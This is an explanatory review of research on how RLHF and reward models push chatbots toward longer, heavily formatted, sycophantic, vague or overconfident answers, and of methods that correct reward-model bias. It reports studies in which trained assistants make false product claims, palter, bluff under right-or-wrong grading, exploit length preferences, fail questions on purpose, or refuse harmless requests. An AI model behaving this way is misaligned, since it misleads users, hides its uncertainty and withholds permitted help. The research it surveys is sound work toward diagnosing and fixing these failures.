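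*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. Training increases agreement with the user if agreement and reward have a positive covariance among the starting model's responses. To a first approximation, this means that the responses that agree have a higher average reward than those that don't.

The same reasoning applies to style. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a list, and their scores average 0.2 points higher than the rest but are otherwise distributed the same way. If β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.5, the ideal policy would use lists in about 60% of its answers.

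That average gap, the "naive effect", is a poor measure of what a reward model itself favors, but it is the better guide to what training will change first, because training acts on everything that accompanies a feature. If a chatbot's technical answers tend to be longer, training it with a reward model that favors length but ignores jargon could still make it use more jargon.

### A slight preference and a large change

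The formulas above assume selection among answers the model already writes. With enough training, a model can learn to write answers well outside that range, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. These Nvidia researchers collected more than 40,000 human comparisons of responses, trained reward models on them, and then used three reward models to train copies of the chatbot Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

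The English reward model was trained on general, scientific and coding questions, and the multilingual one on comparisons in 13 other languages. The third, an older Nvidia model, was a baseline. The table shows average scores on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10.

| Chatbot | Characters per answer | Headings | Bold passages | List items | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
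| Before training | 1,828 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 8.29 |
| Trained with the English reward model | 6,920 | 6.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 9.24 |
| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 1,830 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 8.81 |
| Trained with the baseline reward model | 2,310 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 9.04 |

In the English reward model's training data, the responses people preferred were only 9% to 19% longer than the ones they rejected, but the chatbot's answers became almost four times as long. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that online training let the chatbot exploit the preference for length until its answers were far longer than the typical response in that data. Zhang and colleagues saw similar growth in bold text during online training.

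One prompt asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The original chatbot wrote a tune and explained the symbols in three short paragraphs. After training with the English reward model, the chatbot wrote an introduction, a guide to the notation, a tune, a line-by-line explanation, a list of software and five tips for composing. A beginner might welcome some of that, but the extra text left more room for mistakes. The trained chatbot called the tune's last note a whole note, but by its own explanation the note lasts four eighths, which makes it a half note.

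Training doesn't always have this effect. The chatbot trained with the multilingual reward model gained about half a point on MT Bench without writing longer answers or using more bold text. The English version gained almost a full point, but GPT-4 Turbo, which graded the answers, strongly favored bold text in tests by Zhang and colleagues, so its grades may partly reflect formatting.

A reward model's test scores are a poor predictor of how much training on it will change a chatbot's style. On RM-Bench, the baseline reward model scored 29 points lower on the Hard part, where polish favors the wrong answer, than on the Normal part. The English reward model dropped 15 points and the multilingual one 5. By that measure the baseline has the strongest style bias, yet the English reward model changed the chatbot's style far more than the baseline did.

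The training data doesn't reliably predict how a chatbot's style will change either. In the multilingual data, the preferred responses contained 76% more bold passages than the rejected ones, a larger gap than in any of the English subsets. But the chatbot trained with the multilingual reward model used no more bold text than before.

This may be partly because each chatbot was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The multilingual version was trained on prompts in other languages and then tested mostly in English. A cleaner comparison would use the same prompts for all three chatbots.

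All of these measurements concern polish. The study didn't count hedges, vague claims or refusals, and the folk-tune answer was if anything too forthcoming.

### Vaguer and more confident in a simulated shop

The closest evidence on evasiveness comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. *Machine Bullshit* compares two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

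The main test is a simulated online shop with 1,200 scenarios. A customer choosing among three products can see only their prices, and asks an AI assistant which ones have a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a table of specifications. The customer would most like the cheapest product to have the feature. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario, in which the table shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this unspecified.

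A language model then classified what the assistant said about that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the assistant's table says | Accurate claim, before RLHF | Accurate claim, after | Says the product has the feature, before | Says the product has the feature, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 61.9% | 25.8% | 11.8% | 67.9% |
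| Not specified | 62.3% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Before RLHF, when the assistant had no information about a product feature, it usually said so. Afterward, it said so less than a tenth of the time and mostly told the customer that the product had the feature. Averaged over the three versions, accurate claims fell from 71% to 44%. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Llama-2-7b changed similarly, with honest "unknown" answers falling from 61.7% to 10.9%.

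The researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four kinds of misleading language:

- **Empty rhetoric** sounds persuasive but has no substance, like a car that "combines style, charm, and adventure".
- **Weasel words** avoid a firm statement through vague qualifiers or unnamed authorities.
- **Paltering** uses true statements to mislead, such as citing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks.
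- **Unverified claims** state something as fact without evidence.

Besides the shop, they used 2,400 scenarios in which the model plays an adviser or salesperson, and a set of political questions. All four kinds became more common in all three settings:

| Increase after RLHF | Shop | Advice and sales roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
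| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

In the shopping scenario, where the customer wants to hear yes, the largest increase was in false or misleading assurances, while on political questions, where any firm answer may displease someone, it was in weasel words.

One of the examples shows how vague wording and false confidence could grow together. A customer asks which of three televisions have HDR, a display feature, but the table has no HDR information for any of them. Before RLHF, the assistant says it has no information on HDR, recommends one television anyway, and adds that it isn't certain and that the customer should check the specifications. After RLHF, it says that two of the televisions "are likely to have HDR capability" and "might" meet the requirement.

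Both replies contain hedges, but the earlier one tells the customer that the information is missing, while the later one turns the missing information into encouragement to buy. Counting hedge words would miss this difference. The study's weasel-word category would not reliably catch it either, because the grader's instructions cover ordinary hedges such as "might" and "could" as well as vagueness.

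The rise in weasel words is compatible with the finding that reward models penalize "I'm not entirely sure", because a phrase like "likely to have" can make a claim harder to prove wrong without disappointing the user.

The vague wording also did less harm than the selective truths, or paltering. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each kind of language affected the value people got from their purchases. After RLHF, paltering lowered that value by 0.89 on the study's scale, up from 0.49 before, and unverified claims lowered it by 0.53. Weasel words and empty rhetoric had no significant effect. These are associations, but they suggest that correcting only vague language would not address paltering, which is more harmful.

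Did training make the models worse at reading the table, or just worse at reporting it? To find out, the researchers asked each model separately whether the product had the feature and took the probability of a "yes" as its belief, p. They compared this with what it told the customer, y, which is 1 for a claim that the feature is present and 0 otherwise:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

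The index ranges from 0, when a model's claims perfectly match its beliefs (or perfectly contradict them, as a consistent liar's would), to 1, when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, mostly because the models' claims changed while their beliefs did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one word is a crude measure of belief, but the result suggests that the models still had the information.

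The experiment is limited evidence about chatbots in general. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The reward was a satisfaction rating in a setting where the customer can't check the answer, which encourages this failure. The experiment used none of the general-purpose reward models from the earlier sections. The assistant was also prompted to act as a shop's representative, which may have encouraged sales pitches.

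The counts of misleading language are weaker evidence than the counts of false claims, because misleading language is much harder to judge than whether an assistant said that a television has HDR. Ten people judged each of 30 sample responses and barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI grader matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least eight of the ten people agreed. But an exact figure like 26.8% doesn't mean much if people can't agree on what counts as a weasel word.

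### When neither model can see the evidence

Wen and colleagues found in an experiment that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF, and they presented this as a natural result of standard training. That interpretation is now disputed. In one of their tasks, the policy answered a two-choice question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice, and a reward model scored the argument.

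Other researchers who set out to build on the study examined its code and found that, during training, the policy received only 482 tokens of the story, which was seldom enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. When these researchers reran the training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

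This is the bottom row of the table in the selection example. The policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing.

The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a policy that can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at roughly 50%. When they kept the new policy but shortened the stories again, accuracy dropped considerably, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, but the change of model or prompt must explain some of it.

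Their rerun covered one of the original setups and used no human evaluators. They found a milder version of the problem in the study's programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit.

In reply, the original researchers said that cutting texts short is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who don't have time to read a long document. They stand by their claim that the experiment shows deception nobody intended. The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how much it happens in practice.

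The reply reasonably defends using a reward model that can't check the source, since many real raters can't either. Its defense of a policy that can't see the source is less convincing, because a chatbot that summarizes a report has usually been given the report. The experiment is best read as showing what RLHF does when neither the reward model nor the policy has access to the truth. The shop results fit this reading. False claims increased sharply even when the table showed that the product lacked the feature, but they increased significantly more when the table had no information about it.

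Wen and colleagues also tried the opposite, rewarding the policy only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, so evaluators found them unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. A developer who judged this model by its approval ratings would conclude that the training had accomplished little.

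### Other reasons for evasive or overconfident answers

A chatbot can be evasive even if its reward model doesn't favor evasive answers, because developers influence its style in several other ways. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of how training shapes chatbot prose, lists supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and constitutional methods, in which it learns to follow written principles.

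Training examples alone can make a model evasive. In Kim and Kim's experiment, which involved no reward model, a stock apology in the examples made models refuse more harmless questions. If example answers open with a summary and close with a warning, the model will learn to do the same before RLHF begins.

Written policies can make a model more or less cautious. A rule that a chatbot should stay neutral on elections will produce neutral answers, and a rule against needless caveats will remove some warnings. Developers may use such rules to write examples, instruct raters or grade responses automatically, so a policy can also affect the reward model. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT raters both encouraged and discouraged hedging. When a reward model favors a disclaimer, the raters may have liked it, or they may have been following instructions.

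The system prompt, which gives a chatbot instructions at the start of a conversation, can also make its language more misleading. Liang and colleagues gave existing chatbots a prompt that asked them to serve both a user who wants honest advice and an institution with commercial interests. All four kinds of misleading language increased without further training. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and weasel words rose by 13.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company's chatbot seems evasive, the company's prompt may be part of the reason.

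Asking the same chatbots to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric, by 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini, but reduced weasel words in most of the models. Without any special prompt, weasel words appeared in between 36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 83% (GPT-4o-mini) of responses on political opinions. A deliberate policy of neutrality or a reward model could explain much of that.

Another possible explanation for false confidence is how developers score their models. Most well-known tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, however uncertain the model is. Of the evaluations it reviewed from leading scoreboards, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing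 uncertainty.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same complaint about eight widely cited tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, points out that developers have the same incentive because they want high scores to publish. It considers guessing acceptable for some tasks, such as writing code that may or may not work, but never for facts.

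This incentive can arise without a reward model. When an automatic checker gives a point for each correct solution to a math problem, training will reinforce lucky guesses but never an admission of ignorance. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why models bluff, but not why they are vague, because a vague answer earns no point and a guess might.

Some writers blame RLHF more confidently than the evidence allows. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF inevitably produces systems that speak as if they know, because raters mark down admissions of doubt. One of its examples is a chatbot that predicts a package will arrive in three to five business days, though it has no access to shipping records. The penalties on hedges described earlier make this argument plausible, but the paper is philosophical and has no new data. A model trained only to pass right-or-wrong tests might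 make the same prediction about the package.

DeVilling does make a useful distinction between a model's internal confidence and its wording. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", a reader who trusts the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. Better internal calibration will not help readers unless training also lets the doubt appear in the text.

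### Do current models still guess?

If RLHF inevitably taught models to bluff, all the leading chatbots should do so by now. They don't. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

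The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In fall 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was much higher for OpenAI's newest models, at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Knowledge doesn't explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Carbon didn't avoid mistakes by refusing to answer everything, either. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon had the highest overall AA-Omniscience score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

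That scoring rule makes it possible to estimate how two of the models handled every 100 questions. Carbon scored 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but scored only 46.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Share of non-correct answers that were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

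Fable gave about nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable leads 68 to 59 if only correct answers count, but Carbon leads 54 to 46 if each error subtracts a point (all figures are rounded). Training toward one of these scores will therefore produce a different chatbot than training toward the other.

Guessing rates can also change quickly. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test. The current version has harder questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's higher overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. The company's revised main index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so developers have at least some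 reason to care about both.

The test scores don't show why the companies differ or what kind of reward model each one used. A low guessing rate might come from a reward model that gives credit for "I don't know", from supervised examples, from a penalty for wrong answers during reinforcement learning, or from all three.

The test also covers only factual questions, so a chatbot could do well on it and still answer a request for advice with headings, disclaimers and little substance. It doesn't penalize correct but incomplete answers, either. On a separate test of software questions, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than the previous version because it more often left out key facts.

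## Can better data and training objectives remove the bias?

Developers can reduce a reward model's style bias before or during training, and several methods do so with little loss of overall accuracy. None of them removes every bias, and correcting the bias toward one feature can strengthen the bias toward another. Some studies test only the reward model, so they can't show whether a chatbot trained on the corrected scores would write better answers.

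### Adding pairs in which the style loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored vague answers and didn't penalize jargon as people did, so they tried to correct the same four models with new training pairs. They searched the models' original training data for pairs in which neither response had a given feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing response to add that feature, and the original winner stayed labeled the winner. The researchers used between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature, and for lists and jargon they added 250 ordinary examples.

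| Feature | Change in skew rate (points) | Change in miscalibration rate (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance.

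Lists and sycophancy got slightly worse, probably because the reward models had no excess preference for either one to begin with. In every added pair, only the losing response has the feature, so training lowers the preference for it regardless of how much people like it. People sometimes chose the jargon version, but the new data contains no such cases. A developer who uses this method has to watch the skew rate and stop when it reaches the human rate.

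The researchers also combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in a single training run. The skew rate for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate. The skew rate for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%.

GPT-4o wrote the vague and technical answers for both training and testing, following the same instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4o's kind of vagueness, and might do worse on vague answers from other writers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

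### Changing how much each pair counts

Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept the existing preference data and changed the weight of each pair, a method they call patterning. They started with their Gemma 2 9B baseline, which had shown a strong style bias on RM-Bench. The method has four steps:

1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model, all of which still fit the training data well.
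2. Record each copy's loss on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. If the copies that fit a certain training pair better also do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. A covariance measures this link for each of the 74,508 pairs.
3. Choose a target. The main one asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard.
4. Calculate the smallest changes in weight that should produce the target, then train a new reward model with those weights. Every pair starts with a weight of 1. If a weight falls below zero, swap the pair's winner and loser.

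Raising the loss on Easy makes sense because a reward model that relies on style gets many Easy pairs right for the wrong reason. The table shows percentages averaged over five training runs. The "harmless requests" column covers the Easy pairs in which the correct response answers a harmless request and the wrong one refuses it.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Harmless requests (Easy) | RewardBench 2 |
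|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| One target per split | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets for five kinds of question | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 94.6 | 73.1 |

With one target per split, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points, the Easy score fell by 14.0, and the Normal score hardly moved. The reward model got no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but style influenced its choices much less. On chat questions the bias nearly disappeared, with scores of 66% on Easy, 74% on Normal and 66% on Hard. The reweighting had almost no effect on code.

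As a side effect, the reward model went from nearly always preferring the answer on harmless requests to choosing between the answer and the refusal almost at random. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the losing response was a refusal and the winner was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When they restored the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the 44-point drop shrank to 13 points, and the gain on Hard was still 14.6.

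Needless refusals are usually shorter than real answers. A reward model trained on pairs of the two can learn to prefer length, answering, or both, and a correction that removes one preference tends to remove the other. Length and refusal are both features of cautious institutional prose, yet reducing the preference for length increased the preference for refusal. A developer who corrects for length therefore needs to check refusals as well.

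The new reward model's shift toward refusals depended on style. Its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 75% to 89% when the refusal was the more polished response, but fell from 92% to 75% when the styles matched, so a penalty on polish alone can't explain the change.

Separate targets for each kind of question avoided the problem, but produced a smaller gain on Hard and a larger loss on RewardBench 2. The method reduced the influence of one group of sensible training pairs because they helped the reward model most on Easy, even though they helped on all three splits.

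The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, so the gain is less impressive than it would be on an unrelated test. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours of processing on Nvidia's B200 chips, though developers can reuse those weights. The same weights raised the Hard score by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. SteerRM, which edits a finished reward model without retraining it, achieved gains of up to 13.2 points. The patterning study, too, tested only reward models.

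### A separate score for length

An older approach changes the training objective. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two output layers, one for a quality score and one for a length score. The sum of the two must predict raters' choices in the usual way, and an additional term in the loss separates them:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Here corr is the correlation across a batch of responses. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term discourages the two output layers from using the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

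The correction reduced the rank correlation between length and score from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when raters had chosen the shorter response, the corrected reward model still agreed with them only 45% of the time, compared with 39% for the standard model. Longer responses may still have scored higher because of other things they contained, such as more detail.

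The study also trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms. At most answer lengths, GPT-4 rated policies trained with *ODIN* above those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary training included a length penalty. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and also preferred the *ODIN* policies, although their guidelines included a preference for brevity.

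The main limit is that someone must name and measure the unwanted feature in advance. Counting words is easy, but a similar correction for vagueness would need a reliable vagueness score for every response in the training data.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, proposed a method that doesn't require a list of unwanted features. They reasoned that the quality of a response depends on the prompt, while many stylistic cues do not. Bold text looks the same whatever the question was. For each prompt, they took its own two responses and borrowed four more, the winner and loser from each of two other prompts. Then they labeled the possible pairs by three rules:

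- If both responses were written for the prompt, keep the rater's choice.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

This creates 14 new pairs for each original one. Eight have a single on-topic response, and the other six are ties. If 60% of the original winners contain bold text but only 40% of the losers do, bold text predicts winning in the original data. In the eight new pairs that aren't ties, the prompt's own winner and loser each win four times, and the winners and losers borrowed from other prompts lose equally often. Bold text therefore appears in 50% of the responses on each side and no longer predicts which one wins.

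To save computation, the researchers checked a random half of the new pairs and kept those that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. The new reward model's average score on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, though its score on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They then trained policies with DPO, using each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to every prompt:

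| Reward model | Characters per answer | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT Bench grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,416 | 33.5% | 7.27 |
| *ODIN* | 1,559 | 48.3% | 8.39 |
| *RRM* | 1,723 | 52.5% | 8.31 |
| *RRM* without ties | 1,722 | 51.7% | 8.44 |

The policy trained with *RRM* wrote answers 29% shorter than the standard policy's and received better grades. The ties contributed little. Since neither grade adjusts for formatting, these results are better evidence about verbosity than about style in general.

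Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on these pairs can't depend on cues unrelated to the prompt. That seems too strong, because a reward model could satisfy all three rules by giving a large bonus to on-topic responses and a small extra bonus to on-topic responses that use bold text. The training data still includes the original pairs, in which bold text wins more often, and these would encourage the extra bonus. The shorter answers suggest that the method works for length in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to work for every feature.

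### Changing quality on purpose

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined borrowed prompts with deliberate changes in quality. Their method, Crome, builds its training data as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factuality and relevance.
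2. The same model rewrites a good answer to make it worse in one attribute, and the original wins. It also rewrites a weaker answer to improve one attribute, and the rewrite wins.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original data.

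The plain answer about the Great Wall says that the wall is too narrow to see from the Moon. A rewrite that damages its factuality might say that the wall is too short. The reward model should score the original above this rewrite, but it should score the two equally when they appear under an unrelated question, such as one about baking bread. Rewriting can also change other features, such as length. If the false version is longer, the reward model could learn to penalize length rather than the error, and training on the tied pair discourages this.

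With Δ as the difference between the two scores in a pair, the full loss is

loss = Σ −log sigmoid(Δ) + λ · Σ −½[log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a winner, where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second covers ties, weighted by λ, which the researchers set to 1. A tied pair contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so training pulls the scores together.

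Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with their own version of *RRM*, using the same preference data and the same Gemma 2 9B starting model. Among reward models that score one response at a time, Crome averaged 85.5% on RewardBench and *RRM* averaged 83.5%. Crome scored higher on safety (84.1% versus 73.1%) but lower on difficult chat questions (65.8% versus 69.2%). In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selections 45% of the time and *RRM*'s 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Crome also selected fewer harmful answers to harmful requests, with about the same rate of refusals on harmless ones. The researchers did not use Crome to train a policy.

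Crome's weak point is that a language model decides which attributes count as quality. If it lists a professional tone, the training data will reward formality. LLM judges also favor vague answers more than people do, so a language model might not recognize vagueness as a defect. Wang, Donoway and Murfet point out that the Crome study did not use RM-Bench, so Crome's effect on length and formatting bias is hard to compare with that of patterning.

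Other researchers are working out which ties are worth adding. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model, training on ties that differ only in irrelevant features reduces reliance on those features without harming what the model learns about quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that a tie has no effect if the policy already treats the two responses as equal. It therefore looks for the ties that would reduce the reliance most when a developer can add only some. It creates ties by making a known change to the winning response, so a developer has to know which feature to target, as with *ODIN*.

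### When the wrong kind of document wins

The standard loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't constrain how scores differ between kinds of request. A reward model can score all scientific essays above all advertisements without changing its loss, as long as it ranks the responses within each group correctly. The difference matters when a policy answers a request for an advertisement with something like an essay.

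In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for a catchy advertising phrase about healthy eating, in simple language. The reward model scored a technology article about a "smart" plate (−3.01) above an actual advertisement (−3.15). The researchers added an output layer that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of responses to it. A new term in the loss pulls each response's score toward this prediction, and the developer subtracts the prediction from the score before training the policy. The corrected reward model scored the advertisement (−4.19) above the article (−5.76).

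The subtraction can't have changed the order, because it removes the same amount from every response to a prompt. The change must have come from training with the new term, which could also have affected other preferences. This one example shows how a reward model might come to favor unrequested technical prose without any rater preferring it, but not how often such prose wins.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

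Hedges need a different correction because the right score for a hedge depends on whether the answer is correct. Training on pairs in which the hedged version always loses would strengthen reward models' existing penalty on hedging, while training on pairs in which it always wins would teach them to reward boilerplate.

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favor high confidence ratings on both good and bad responses, and they tried two corrections. In one, they changed the reward model's training data by attaching high and low confidence ratings to the responses in each preference pair. They then trained the model to prefer the high rating on the chosen response and the low rating on the rejected one.

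The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during reinforcement learning. In outline, the adjusted reward is

r + w · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, r̄ a running average of recent scores, s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w the strength of the adjustment. Suppose w is 1 and an answer scores one point above average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.4 points, and stating 20% subtracts 0.3. If the answer scores one point below average, the signs reverse.

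Leng and colleagues trained policies with both corrections. The policies' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than after ordinary RLHF, and their performance on other measures was comparable. But neither correction checks whether an answer is right. If the reward model overrates polished wrong answers, the policy will learn to state high confidence in them. The formula also encourages extreme ratings because the adjustment is linear in s. A policy whose expected score is even slightly above average maximizes its reward by stating 100% confidence.

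A proper scoring rule avoids both problems when someone knows the correct answer. Under such a rule, a model gets the best average score by stating its true confidence. The best-known example is the Brier score, (s − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A reward can combine it with credit for being right:

reward = c − (s − c)²

Consider a model with a 70% chance of being right:

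| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model scores best by stating 70%. In general, if p is the true chance of being right and s is the stated confidence, the average Brier score is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The model can't reduce the first term by changing what it states, and the second is zero only when s equals p. The square is essential because if the penalty were the plain difference between s and the outcome c, the same model would do best by claiming 100%.

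The credit for being right is also essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt would score −0.21 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. With the credit included, the absurd answer still scores 0, but the honest attempt averages 0.49. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that some rewards for doubt did lead trained models to fail questions on purpose.

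These rewards work only for questions with checkable answers, so they can't be used to train how confident a model sounds when advising someone on whether to change careers. They also train the model's numerical confidence rather than its wording, so readers benefit only if the developer shows them the number or trains the prose to match it.

### Competing rewards for needless refusals

A fixed bonus or penalty can't correct needless refusals either, because whether a refusal deserves credit depends on the request. Kim and Kumar suspected that models refuse too often partly because their reasoning merely confirms a decision they have already made. The four open models they examined rarely explored a harmful reading of a request, and when they did, their final answers tended to become more harmful.

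On harmful requests, Kim and Kumar's method gives a higher reward the more harmful the reasoning is, up to a cap, and the safer the final answer is. An automatic moderation tool scores both. On harmless requests, the method rewards helpful answers. Kim and Kumar expected that training a model to think through a dangerous reading of a request, and then return to a safe answer, would make it better at telling dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

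When the reward for reasoning and the reward for the answer were added together and applied to the whole response, the model quickly learned to give safe answers. After that, its reasoning on harmful requests kept getting more harmful, and its answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Training became stable only when each reward applied only to its own part of the response.

Kim and Kumar trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and tested how often it resisted attempts to extract harmful answers and how often it complied with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The policy scored 0.930 on a combination of the two rates, compared with 0.910 for the version with added rewards and 0.892 for one rewarded only for its final answer. A model from earlier work with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

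These differences are modest, and the combined score favors models that do well on one rate and poorly on the other. It is the square root of the average of the squared rates, so a model that refused everything would score 0.71, compared with 0.50 under an ordinary average. The method also deliberately fills the reasoning with harmful content, which could be a problem wherever users can read it.

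The compliance rate counts any response that isn't a refusal, so a vague answer that avoids the question could count as compliance. The experiment therefore shows fewer needless refusals, but not necessarily less evasion. Part of the helpfulness reward also came from a Skywork reward model, so a policy trained this way could refuse less often and still learn to overuse bold text and avoid hedges.

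## Can a finished reward model be corrected?

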